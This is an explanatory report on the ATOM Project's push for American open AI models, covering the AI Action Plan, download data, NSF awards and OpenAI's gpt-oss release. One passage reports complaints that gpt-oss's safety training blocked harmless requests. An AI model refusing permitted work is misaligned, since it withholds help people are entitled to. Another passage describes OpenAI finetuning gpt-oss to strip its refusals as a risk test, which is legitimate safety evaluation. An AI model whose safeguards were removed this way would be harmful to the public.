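# The ATOM Project and the American open-model push of 2025: the AI Action Plan, gpt-oss, Nemotron and Reflection AI

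## What the ATOM Project asked for in August 2025

The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) is a campaign for American laboratories to build leading open AI models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, launched it on 4 August 2025 with an essay, a website and a list of supporters. The campaign concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lambert complained that the best downloadable ones now came from China. The White House had published an AI Action Plan favorable to open models twelve days before the launch, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models the day after it. In the following months, Nvidia put more effort into its Nemotron models, and the startup Reflection AI raised $2 billion to build open models. The timing does not show that the campaign caused any of the later events.

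A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's own service. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model. A fully open model, such as Ai2's Olmo models, also comes with its training data and training code so that others can study and reproduce it. The programmer Simon Willison noted in February 2024 that Ai2 had published the whole dataset behind the first Olmo models, mostly web pages, Wikipedia, old books and computer code.

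Developers train language models in stages. They first train a base model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions or reason through problems. Anyone who has the weights can continue the training, which is called finetuning, and the resulting model is called a derivative. A model's license determines what people may do with it. A permissive license, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows use, change and resale with few conditions.

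### From "American DeepSeek" to ATOM

Lambert first set out the idea on 4 July 2025 in *The American DeepSeek Project*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models Lambert considered the first since ChatGPT to reach the frontier (the level of the most capable models at a given date) under a permissive license. He wanted a fully open American model of the same scale within two years. He defined the goal by scale because he expected efficiency gains to make a model of that size far better by 2027 than V3 had been. The goal was still modest in capability, since fully open models in 2027 would match the closed models of 2025. At the time, the best fully open models were only catching up with the original GPT-4. Lambert wrote that he wanted to do the work at Ai2 but that Ai2 could not do it alone.

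The new name came a month later. Lambert explained in early 2026, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, that audiences in Washington had not liked "American DeepSeek". He launched ATOM in a personal capacity, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*, and presented it as a community movement, without a fund or an organization. In an interview excerpted by Price (2025), in *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*, he said his strategy was to win over key people in the field rather than seek mass support, and that he had also talked to policymakers.

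### The argument

In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, Lambert starts with how researchers work. A student with an idea for a better training method needs a model to test it on. Closed models are rarely suitable because outsiders can't inspect their parameters or freely change them, so people base papers, tools and startups on the good models they can download. Google's researchers published the Transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and everyone else built on it. Lambert says American companies have since moved away from sharing their work openly, while Chinese companies have made it standard practice.

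His main example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a research topic that boomed in 2025. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math or coding problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Researchers did most of this work on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, because Qwen was good at math and code. But outsiders do not have Qwen's full training data, so when a Qwen model improves after a new kind of training, they cannot easily tell whether the method is good or merely draws out what the model had already seen. This is the scientific reason for wanting fully open models, and it does not depend on Qwen being Chinese.

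In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3 was ahead of every open Chinese model. By August 2025 Chinese organizations had made all ten of the top open models on LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. They had also made the top three open models on Artificial Analysis's index of test scores. Lambert counted at least five Chinese labs whose open models matched or beat the best American one. He contrasted them with Meta, whose Llama 4 had disappointed in April, and compared the competition to a race between one runner and a team of five.

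The comparison is a little unfair to the other American labs. Lambert himself named Google's Gemma among the leading American open models. In November 2025 he added a list of thirteen American builders to the project's website, *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, and commented that the country had about as many labs releasing good models as China, roughly twenty. Many of the American labs released smaller models under more restrictive licenses, however, and only Meta released large open models.

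Lambert concludes from this that the United States should build the best open models, so that the best research happens there and American companies profit from it. This step in his argument has the least evidence. American researchers can download Qwen too, and they can publish and sell at home what they discover with it. Lambert replies that the maker of an open technology gains attention and influence, as the history of open-source software suggests. That is plausible, but he does not measure the effect. He also agreed with a fellow guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Chinese releases may be good for American companies by encouraging them to release better open models of their own.

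Security is a smaller part of the case. Lambert mentions fears of backdoors, insecure code and censored answers in Chinese models, though in July he had called such malicious behavior very unlikely in the near future. He told Fridman that a story about an authoritarian state and a superintelligent machine would have spread further, but that he had deliberately talked about science and innovation instead.

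Some people in AI would rather ban the release of open models, which they consider too dangerous. Lambert thinks a ban would fail because training costs between $1 million and $100 million, which many groups around the world can afford, and keeping their models out would require an American version of China's Great Firewall. That is a fair point about foreign models, but it leaves open whether Americans should release stronger ones.

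### What the download counts show

Most of the numbers in the essay come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In August 2025 the leading American models and the leading Chinese models each had a total of about 300 million downloads, and the Chinese total was growing faster. American models still had more derivatives overall, but over 40 percent of new derivatives each month were based on Qwen, while Llama's share had dropped from nearly 50 percent in the fall of 2024 to 15 percent.

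Lambert and Brand (2026) continued the count in *The ATOM Report*. In their data, China passed the United States in late July 2025, days before the launch, and then widened its lead.

| Cumulative downloads (millions) | March 2025 | August 2025 (approximate) | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 177 | 300 | 723 |
| China | 97 | 300 | 1,150 |
| Europe | 65 | 100 | 163 |

American downloads quadrupled in a year, but Chinese downloads grew twelvefold. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about four-fifths of the Chinese total. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

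Downloads are a crude measure of use. Hugging Face counts one whenever a person or program requests a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds to the total each time, while a company that copies the weights once and serves a million customers from its own machines adds only one. The count also largely excludes traffic from cloud services that keep their own copies and from other platforms such as ModelScope. Small models gain the most from automated requests, and models under 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of all downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese labs combined. Qwen's lead is thus largely in small models. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47 percent of downloads.

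The series also combines two data sources. Up to 10 July 2025 it uses figures that Hugging Face supplied for six large developers, with abnormal spikes filtered out. From August 2025 the monthly increases come from Lambert and Brand's own daily records, which cover every public model and are unfiltered. Some of the later growth may reflect that change, but it seems less likely to explain a Chinese lead of more than 400 million.

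Data on actual use support the same conclusion. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, measures how much text those models process. Among the ten open models its customers used most each month, the Chinese share of that text rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months. These data cover only one marketplace.

To compare individual models, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which sets a model against others of similar size at the same age:

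RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads of model m in the t days since its release, and C₁₀ is the number that the tenth-ranked model in the same size class b had reached at that age. A score above 1 means that the model has more downloads than the tenth-ranked model had at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, compared with 24,000 for the tenth-ranked model in its class, which gives it a score of about 7. RAM still counts automated requests, but it keeps a small model from looking more successful than a large one merely because it is small.

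### Six tests

Lambert did not number his demands. Six of them are definite enough to hold a model or a laboratory against.

1. The model performs at the frontier. Lambert wanted open models that rank with the best in the world, and he put the necessary size at 200 to 600 billion parameters or more, in a mixture of experts (MoE). A model of this design uses only a small part of its parameters for each piece of text, which makes it cheaper to run: DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion at a time. On the website Lambert later lowered the bottom of the range to 100 billion.

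2. It belongs to a family of sizes, from models that fit on a phone to models for the hardest work. Most tasks do not need the largest model, and most researchers cannot afford to run it.

3. The developer releases the training data, the training code, the base model and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved in the course of training. Lambert's wording is softer here than the project's name, since he calls this the "best outcome" and not a condition. He was firmer in the interview that Price excerpted, where he insisted that not all "open" models are equal and that the project was about fully open ones.

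4. The license is permissive. Llama had succeeded in spite of terms that could send a business to its lawyers, whereas Qwen and other Chinese families had adopted simpler ones.

5. A laboratory has at least 10,000 leading GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and a directive to release what it trains. Lambert thought that the same money spread over many small projects would not produce a leading model. For that reason he considered the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program that gives researchers access to computing, data and models, useful but insufficient.

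6. Frontier open models arrive within 6 to 12 months, which from the launch date means between February and August 2026.

The number of labs Lambert called for changed. His headline recommendation in August was "at least one lab", but later in the same essay he called for multiple clusters of 10,000 GPUs and multiple centers that could learn from each other. He later changed the headline on the website to multiple labs. One lab is best read as the minimum. The deadline had changed even more since July, when he allowed two years.

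### Cost, supporters and interests

Lambert told the Washington Post that access to 10,000 top GPUs would cost at least $100 million. The passage on Slashdot gives no period for that sum, and Lambert gave none when he told Fridman that roughly $100 million would pay for open models within about a generation of the closed labs' best. Only the July estimate covers a stated period, with $100 million to $500 million needed over two years, mostly for computing. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, $100 million pays for 10,000 of them for about seven months. Two years would cost about $350 million, so the lower figure is better understood as the cost of getting started.

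More than a dozen well-known people signed at the launch, including Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face; the investor Bill Gurley; the Stanford professor Christopher Manning; Oleksii Kuchaiev, a director of applied research at Nvidia; and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, whose main products are closed. Kwon is not among the fifteen notable signatories listed on a later version of the project's website. Signing did not commit anyone to provide money or chips. As far as Lambert knew in early 2026, no one serving in government had signed publicly.

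Lambert and some of the campaign's supporters stood to gain if it succeeded. He led post-training (the stages after the base model) for Olmo at Ai2, according to *Nathan Lambert*, a profile by the research mentoring program MATS. Ai2 was an obvious candidate for the computing he was asking for, and its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, signed. Lambert announced his departure from Ai2 in June 2026 in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. By mid-2026 he had disclosed an advising agreement with Arcee AI, according to PulseAugur's *AI Analyst Nathan Lambert Reframes Blog for Open Science Mission*, a summary of his post. Arcee builds open models, and in November 2025 Lambert named it on the ATOM website as one of four American developers to watch most closely. In October 2026 Interconnects introduced Trillium Labs, which Hugging Face's *Trillium Labs* page lists as a non-profit and connects with Lambert's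 account.

Lambert disclosed in *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, published on Interconnects, that he had co-written Ai2's official comment on the AI Action Plan and talked privately with White House staff.

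## The July 2025 AI Action Plan's support for open models

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommendations to federal agencies on subjects from the power grid to chip exports, on 23 July 2025. President Trump had ordered it in January, and three officials wrote it: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The plan is not a law and has no budget of its own. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted that its main proposals rely on tools the federal government already has. Trump signed three executive orders the same day to put parts of the plan into effect. They covered permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models the government buys, but not open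 models.

### Why the White House wanted open models

The plan's section on open models has two paragraphs and five recommendations, archived in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, the White House argues that startups can use open models flexibly without depending on a closed model's provider. Many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to such a provider, and academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The White House also argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so America needs leading open models "founded on American values".

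This is close to Lambert's argument. In commentary on Interconnects the same day, he described the passage about American values and global standards as the entire motivation for his American DeepSeek Project. The reference to training data suggests fully open models, but the White House grouped open-source and open-weight models together, defining them as models that anyone can download and modify. A company could therefore meet all of the section's goals by releasing only weights.

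The same paragraph leaves the decision whether to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and says the government should create a supportive environment. Lambert thought this explained why the leading Western companies released so few open models. He reasoned that if the country expects open models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the government can mostly avoid interfering. Otherwise, someone has to build organizations that have no commercial reason to hold their models back. The ATOM Project was asking for such an organization, a laboratory with instructions to publish what it trains, but nothing in the section would create one.

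Lambert still welcomed the plan, because the executive branch has few ways to provide funding but can send a strong signal to the rest of government and to industry. He thought the signal was clear and the reasons were right. He contrasted the plan with President Biden's executive order on AI, which barely addressed open models except to group them with the models that needed tests before release if their training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A later report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, was far more positive about open models but had less power to set the agenda.

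Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), a comment from the London foreign policy institute, describes the support for open models as unexpected but clearly intended to challenge China's lead. It suggests that middle powers such as Britain might benefit, since their companies could build on American open models without upsetting Washington. But the White House also wanted to export complete packages of American chips, models and software, which Chatham House expected to make the buyers dependent. That conflicts with the support for open models, which appeal to governments worried about dependence largely because a country that runs one on its own computers can keep running it whatever the supplier does.

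In FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025), the technology policy analyst Daniel Castro said that supporting open models was the "right call" because it would lower barriers for American developers and spread American standards abroad. FedScoop also noted that the White House did not encourage federal agencies to use open-source AI. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had argued in 2023 that government purchasing could give open-source technology the market it lacked. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies thought the plan was the wrong place for such detailed instructions, because proprietary software is often appropriate.

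Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. Chinese researchers had reportedly developed military applications with Meta's Llama. The worry has some merit, and it applies more to the fully open models that Lambert wanted than to open weights, because training data and code also show a competitor how to build the next model. It had limited practical importance in the summer of 2025 because the best open models were already Chinese, but it would matter more if an American laboratory released a model well ahead of them.

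### The five recommendations

The White House's first recommendation was a better financial market for computing power. A startup or research laboratory that wants 1,000 GPUs often has to commit to two or three years to get a low price, as Lambert explained, and GPUs rented on demand tend to cost more. Commodity buyers can buy for immediate delivery on a spot market, or agree now on a price for later delivery on a forward market. The White House wanted federal agencies and industry to help similar markets for computing mature.

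Such a market could make a large training run easier to afford. At $2 an hour per GPU, a laboratory that rented 10,000 GPUs only for a three-month main run would pay about $43 million, an eighth of the price for two years. But Lambert also wanted the GPUs for continual experiments alongside the main run, and short rentals suit those less well. He mentioned that Congress had already taken a partial step by letting companies count the cost of training AI as research spending for tax purposes, but he thought this helped mainly large companies.

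The second and third recommendations concerned the NAIRR, the research computing program that the National Science Foundation had started as a pilot in 2024. The White House wanted technology companies to contribute more computing, models, data and software to the pilot, and a "lean and sustainable" organization to run the program afterward. Lambert supported both recommendations and had defended the NAIRR in November 2024, when its funding was uncertain. He described it as a way to give many researchers small amounts of computing, which is crucial for their work but does not produce a leading open model.

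By the fall of 2025, the NAIRR pilot had connected more than 400 research teams with resources from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. Executive Gov reported that by September 2026 it had supported more than 800 projects and had "more than 25" partners. The pilot was reaching more researchers without an obvious increase in the number of companies behind it. The work is mostly of the kind Lambert described. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, for example, describes a model that identifies agricultural pests, which researchers trained on 134 million images with text descriptions.

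Setting up the permanent organization took just over a year. NSF invited proposals on 2 September 2025 in its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), and a year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). The new center will run the NAIRR's website, coordinate the institutions that supply computing, and train and support users. It may not spend the money on research or on buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's summary of the call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if it could, each year's $7 million would rent 10,000 GPUs for only about two weeks.

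The fourth recommendation was a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, in which OSTP would set priorities for federal research money. This was the one place where the government could have made a large open model an explicit goal of its spending. Lambert considered the plan a logical next step and noted that AI was one of the few fields to gain in NSF's proposed budget for 2026, though he found the overall state of American research funding "completely dire". *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OSTP still owed an AI plan in August 2026, probably this one.

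Finally, the White House asked NTIA to convene interested parties and encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* noted that NTIA had also run the public consultation on open weights under Biden. Lambert had not expected this recommendation and thought it would be hard to carry out. He still liked it, because American companies release few open models mainly because doing so lacks business value, and more users could change that. However, the recommendation does not specify American models, and a small business looking for a capable model under a simple license in 2025 might well have chosen Qwen.

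### Concentrated and scattered computing

Lambert's main warning was that if the government spread a large pool of computing power across all of academia, no one place would have enough to train a model. He thought OSTP understood this and hoped it would follow through.

If the government could pay for 10,000 GPUs, it could put them all in one laboratory or give 100 each to 100 universities. A training run that takes the laboratory 30 days would take one of the universities 3,000 days, or more than eight years, and the model would be obsolete by then. The universities could not easily combine their GPUs, because GPUs in a training run exchange results continually and the connections between campuses are much slower than those inside a data center. The scattered GPUs are better for other purposes, because a hundred groups can finetune existing models, test them and try out a hundred different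 ideas. Most academic AI research is work of this kind.

The two uses of computing power depend on each other. Lambert feared that without better fully open models, academics would have plenty of computing power but no models to study that resembled those at the frontier. He therefore gave himself about 18 months to finish the American DeepSeek Project, a deadline he shortened again when he launched ATOM.

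NSF's later spending went partly in the direction Lambert had warned about. In August 2026, NSF announced regional computing hubs for researchers, students and educators, in partnership with state and local governments. The $100 million program will support ten hubs at first, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). The sum happens to equal Lambert's minimum estimate for access to 10,000 GPUs, so an even division would give each hub about 1,000, before any contributions from state and local partners. That is a lot for university research but too little for a frontier model. NSF did not set up the hubs to build one, so its priorities differed from Lambert's.

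Lambert had some access to policymakers through Ai2's official comment and his conversations with White House staff, but this does not show that he influenced them. By CSET's count, more than 10,000 people and organizations answered the government's request for comments, and prominent respondents commonly recommended support for open models.

The Action Plan's influence on the ATOM Project is easier to see than any influence in the other direction. In the ATOM essay on Interconnects, Lambert cited the plan as a turning point in how Americans perceived open models, but said there was still a long way to go to back up its vision with "artifacts and actions". He also credited the White House with seeing more clearly that the benefits of open models far outweigh the risks measured so far. That is generous, because the plan's section on open models lists benefits and does not discuss risks.

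### The award to Ai2

The government's largest identifiable contribution to fully open models was separate from the five recommendations. On 14 August 2025, ten days after the ATOM launch, Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project to build models that handle images and other data as well as text. Ai2 leads the project, with research teams at four universities, and is to release the models with their data, code and documentation. In NSF's announcement, Kratsios said the partnership "puts the Action Plan to work".

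Neither the Action Plan nor the ATOM Project can have prompted Ai2's application for its NSF award, though the plan may have helped the award through its last stage. The award number in NSF's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, a copy of the official record, is 2413244. The first two digits of such numbers normally give the fiscal year in which NSF received the proposal, which would be 2024, when Biden was president.

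The money also arrives gradually, since the award runs until July 2030 and NSF had formally committed $18.1 million of its $75 million by June 2026. Nvidia's contribution includes a software platform and HGX B300 systems, which contain the company's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, according to Wells in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*.

Ai2 announced in *Open by design* (May 2026) that the new cluster was running. It did not give the number of GPUs and explained that it had put efficient use and sharing of the machines ahead of "raw scale". As a rough guide to the cluster's size, the $152 million budget would rent about 1,700 GPUs for five years at $2 per GPU-hour. A B300 is considerably faster than the H100 on which Lambert based his estimate, but the award also has to pay for people and other costs. The cluster is therefore very probably well short of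 the equivalent of 10,000 H100s.

Ai2 defends a smaller cluster by arguing that openness makes each hour of computing more useful. It estimated that in some cases 82 percent of the effort of training goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. A closed laboratory keeps the results of that work to itself, so its competitors have to repeat the experiments. This is a good argument for publishing everything, and it supports Lambert's scientific case for fully open models, but openness does not replace the computing needed to train a very large one.

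The results so far fit that description. Molmo 2, a model with 8 billion parameters that can analyze video, beat Ai2's earlier 72-billion-parameter model on key tests. Olmo Hybrid, a language model with a new design, matched earlier models with about half the training data in some cases. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, that Ai2 released on 30 November 2026 along with training code and intermediate checkpoints. They are meant for researchers with modest computing resources. The lower of Lambert's two minimum sizes for a frontier model, 100 billion parameters, is about 37 times the size of the largest of these models.

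In March 2026, while Ai2 was building the cluster, its chief executive and some of its top researchers left for Microsoft, GeekWire reported. The interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said that Ai2 remained committed to open models. OMAI is the closest federal effort to the laboratory Lambert asked for, since it combines public money with a commitment to full openness in a single organization, but it lacks the scale he called for.

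### Federal policy in 2026

In 2026 the administration became more concerned about the most capable models, but it did not turn against open ones. In June Trump signed an executive order that allows the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American press accounts. The White House presented the details to the leading AI companies on 4 August. The review would be voluntary and would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the exemption covers American companies' open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish the rules.

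Under Biden's order, models needed testing if their training used enough computing, whether they were open or closed. The new review applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and cyberattack. Open developers therefore avoid a delay before release, in keeping with the supportive environment promised in 2025. But Xinhua reported that open-weight models could become subject to review later if their capabilities improved sharply. An American open model that reached the frontier performance Lambert demands could be the first to lose this exemption.

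Later that month OSTP published a national security strategy for science and technology that lists 15 critical areas in which the United States intends to lead, including AI, which has 12 subfields. Stan found no mention of open weights or open-source software development in its 24 pages. OSTP wrote that the lists are not comprehensive, so the omission does not reverse the 2025 policy. But it suggests that open models were a lower priority in the government's security planning than the phrase "geostrategic value" had implied a year earlier.

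## OpenAI's gpt-oss release, one day after the project's launch

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, the day after Lambert launched the ATOM Project. They were the company's first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The project cannot have prompted the release, because OpenAI had planned it for months. In January, after DeepSeek's success, chief executive Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about opening its models. He announced the open models in March (Fortune, 2025). heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely in July over safety concerns.

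DeepSeek is more likely to have influenced OpenAI. Interconnected, a technology blog separate from Lambert's Interconnects, argued that DeepSeek-R1 had paved the way for gpt-oss. Both are permissively licensed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Altman's remark in January also suggests that DeepSeek had an influence.

### The two models

Both models are mixtures of experts. Each of the 36 layers in gpt-oss-120b contains 128 small networks, called experts, and only four of them process any given token (a word or piece of a word), so the model uses about 4 percent of its parameters for each token. The smaller model has fewer experts per layer and uses about 17 percent.

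| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer (active) | 128 (4) | 32 (4) |
| Memory required | 80 GB | 16 GB |

The whole model has to fit in memory even though only a small part of it is active at a time, so OpenAI stored most of the parameters in a format that takes a little over 4 bits each. At 16 bits each, 117 billion parameters would fill 234 GB and need three 80 GB GPUs. In the smaller format they take roughly 62 GB and fit on one GPU. The 20b version can run on a good laptop. Both models handle only text.

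OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) compared the two models with the company's own closed reasoning models. The larger one beat o3-mini. It also matched or beat the newer o4-mini in competition programming, general problem solving and tool use, and beat it on competition mathematics and health questions. The smaller one performed about as well as o3-mini. *The Re-Opening of OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was less favorable, placing the models generally ahead of o3-mini but behind o4-mini and the larger o3. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, was impressed that downloadable models came anywhere near the performance of these closed models.

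OpenAI also wrote that its models outperformed open models of similar size, but its announcement included no scores for Qwen, DeepSeek or any other Chinese family, the comparison that mattered most to the ATOM Project. Users who made that comparison themselves reached different conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* includes reactions from one programmer who found gpt-oss-120b smarter than DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, and from another who called it atrocious next to Kimi and Qwen. Faulty setups may explain some of the disagreement. When Håvard Ihle tested the larger model on the WeirdML benchmark, it scored 35.5 percent when a routing service chose the host and 40.2 percent when he picked a particular host himself.

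### Lambert's review

Lambert reviewed the models on the day of their release in the *Interconnects* article *gpt-oss: OpenAI validates the open ecosystem (finally)*. He praised the Apache 2.0 license, which even lets developers use the models' output to train other models. He also noted that OpenAI had revealed more of its technology than in any earlier release. For the first time, outsiders could read the unedited reasoning of an OpenAI model.

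Most of the post is about why OpenAI would give away something that competes with its own products. Developers were paying $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini, and Lambert estimated that gpt-oss would cost at least ten times less to run. He called this a "scorched earth policy" on the market for models sold through APIs. One explanation he considered was that OpenAI wanted to make every cheaper closed model uncompetitive just before releasing GPT-5, and hoped GPT-5 would win the top of the market. Another was that the company no longer saw its models as its main advantage, since ChatGPT would soon have a billion weekly users.

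Both explanations are guesses, but the announcement fits them. OpenAI presented the open models as a complement to its paid service and directed customers who wanted image input or built-in tools to that service. A company that releases models for commercial reasons can stop when those reasons no longer apply, so a laboratory with a standing instruction to publish would be worth more to the project than a single generous release.

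Lambert still gave OpenAI a "very strong grade", writing that American open models had been in such a "dire spot" that any step in the right direction was welcome.

### Measured against the project's tests

The first test requires frontier performance and a size to match. With 117 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b is well below Lambert's original minimum of 200 billion but above his later one of 100 billion. He considered it to be at the frontier of open models, but it was not at the overall frontier, since o3 was stronger and GPT-5 came out two days later.

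OpenAI did little better on the second test, offering a family of model sizes. Altman said the smaller model could run on a phone, but it needs 16 GB of memory, which few phones have. Mowshowitz had hoped for a model that would fit on a standard phone. Lambert pointed out that researchers work best with base models that have 1 to 7 billion parameters and are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. OpenAI released none, and he predicted that researchers would keep using Qwen almost exclusively.

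The models fail the third test completely. OpenAI did not release the training data, training code, base models or intermediate checkpoints. It did publish its tokenizer and sample code for running the models. It disclosed little about the training data except that the text was mostly English, with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge.

OpenAI did not release the training data for gpt-oss, and within days users were speculating about what it contained. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, the smaller model scored 6.7 out of 100, while other models of about its size scored between 10 and 12. Some of the users Mowshowitz quoted guessed that OpenAI had trained it mainly on text written by other models, perhaps to avoid copyright disputes. One suspected that the company had deliberately removed general knowledge to protect ChatGPT from a free competitor. These theories remain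 guesses without the data that a fully open model would provide, and a researcher who finetunes gpt-oss faces the same uncertainty as with Qwen.

On the license, the fourth test, the models pass without qualification.

OpenAI has the chips that the fifth test requires but no directive to release the models it trains on them. Its model card, the technical description published with a model, says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs. A cluster of 10,000 could do that in under nine days, and at $2 an hour it would cost $4.2 million. That is far less than Lambert's $100 million, but it excludes the cost of failed experiments, data preparation and the closed models whose methods OpenAI reused. A new laboratory would have to pay for most of that itself.

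OpenAI was well ahead of the sixth test's deadline of August 2026, but with models that meet the first test only in part.

### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the release was a "huge mistake". He agreed that the models were good at the kinds of reasoning OpenAI had trained them for. But he thought they had little general knowledge and that their safety training interfered with harmless requests, and many users reported trouble with tools. One user could not get gpt-oss to recognize the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise". He doubted that gpt-oss would be used for much except distillation into Chinese models, because people who wanted a good cheap model could rent Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.

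Distillation means training one model on the output of another. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its closed models but not of gpt-oss, so gpt-oss is a cheap source of training text and may help competitors work out OpenAI's methods. Mowshowitz expected Chinese companies to use this to narrow the gap with American ones, and commentators to then cite the narrower gap as proof that export controls on chips had failed. He blamed everyone who had pushed for the release so that America could lead in open models. That description fits the White House and the ATOM Project, though he named neither.

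Mowshowitz thought gpt-oss was too weak to use but good enough to copy, because it could be strong in the narrow areas where distillation is useful and still too uneven for daily work. Given the download figures, his doubt about its usefulness now looks too pessimistic. His warning about distillation is harder to judge, because Chinese open models were already gaining before August 2025, so their continued gains are weak evidence that gpt-oss helped them.

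### Testing for dangerous finetuning

A developer can correct or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. OpenAI filtered some material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards out of the training data and taught the models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo such refusals. Lambert expected OpenAI to publish a method for preventing this. The company instead assumed that an attacker would succeed and measured how dangerous the resulting model would be.

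OpenAI further trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests, making separate versions with improved skills in biology and in cybersecurity. It assessed them under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on dangerous capabilities, and concluded that neither reached the level it defines as "High", even with its own advanced training methods. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not add much to the biological capabilities of open models, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method.

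Several people who worry about open weights gave OpenAI credit. David Manheim, who opposes releasing the weights of frontier models, said the company had acted about as responsibly as possible, though he called that a very low bar. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a chance of about 25 percent that the model would count as "High" in hindsight, but still thought the release made the world safer on balance.

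Mowshowitz approved of the testing but questioned the conclusion. He thought one of the biology results was potentially a substantial jump, and gpt-oss is much cheaper to run than the Chinese models OpenAI compared it with. He also saw a problem with judging a release by what is already available. If every developer may go slightly beyond the best existing open model, each release raises the baseline for the next, and many small steps can add up to a large increase in risk. A fixed threshold like OpenAI's guards against this, but only at companies that have one. Mowshowitz saw no sign that Meta or DeepSeek ran comparable tests before their releases.

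Lambert, by contrast, thought the release showed that the fears OpenAI's leaders had expressed about open models in 2023 were overblown, at least for text-only models. In 2026 he wrote on Interconnects that people had called open weights extremely dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2, and again in 2023, when it released GPT-4. The alarm passed both times. He thinks critics wrongly assume that the gap between open and closed models is fixed, but he expects the best open models to fall further behind.

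Those false alarms are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but they concerned much weaker models than the ones to come. OpenAI's test also implies that the company would not publish a model's weights at some level of capability. An open model that fully met Lambert's first test would be closer to that level than gpt-oss was.

### Adoption

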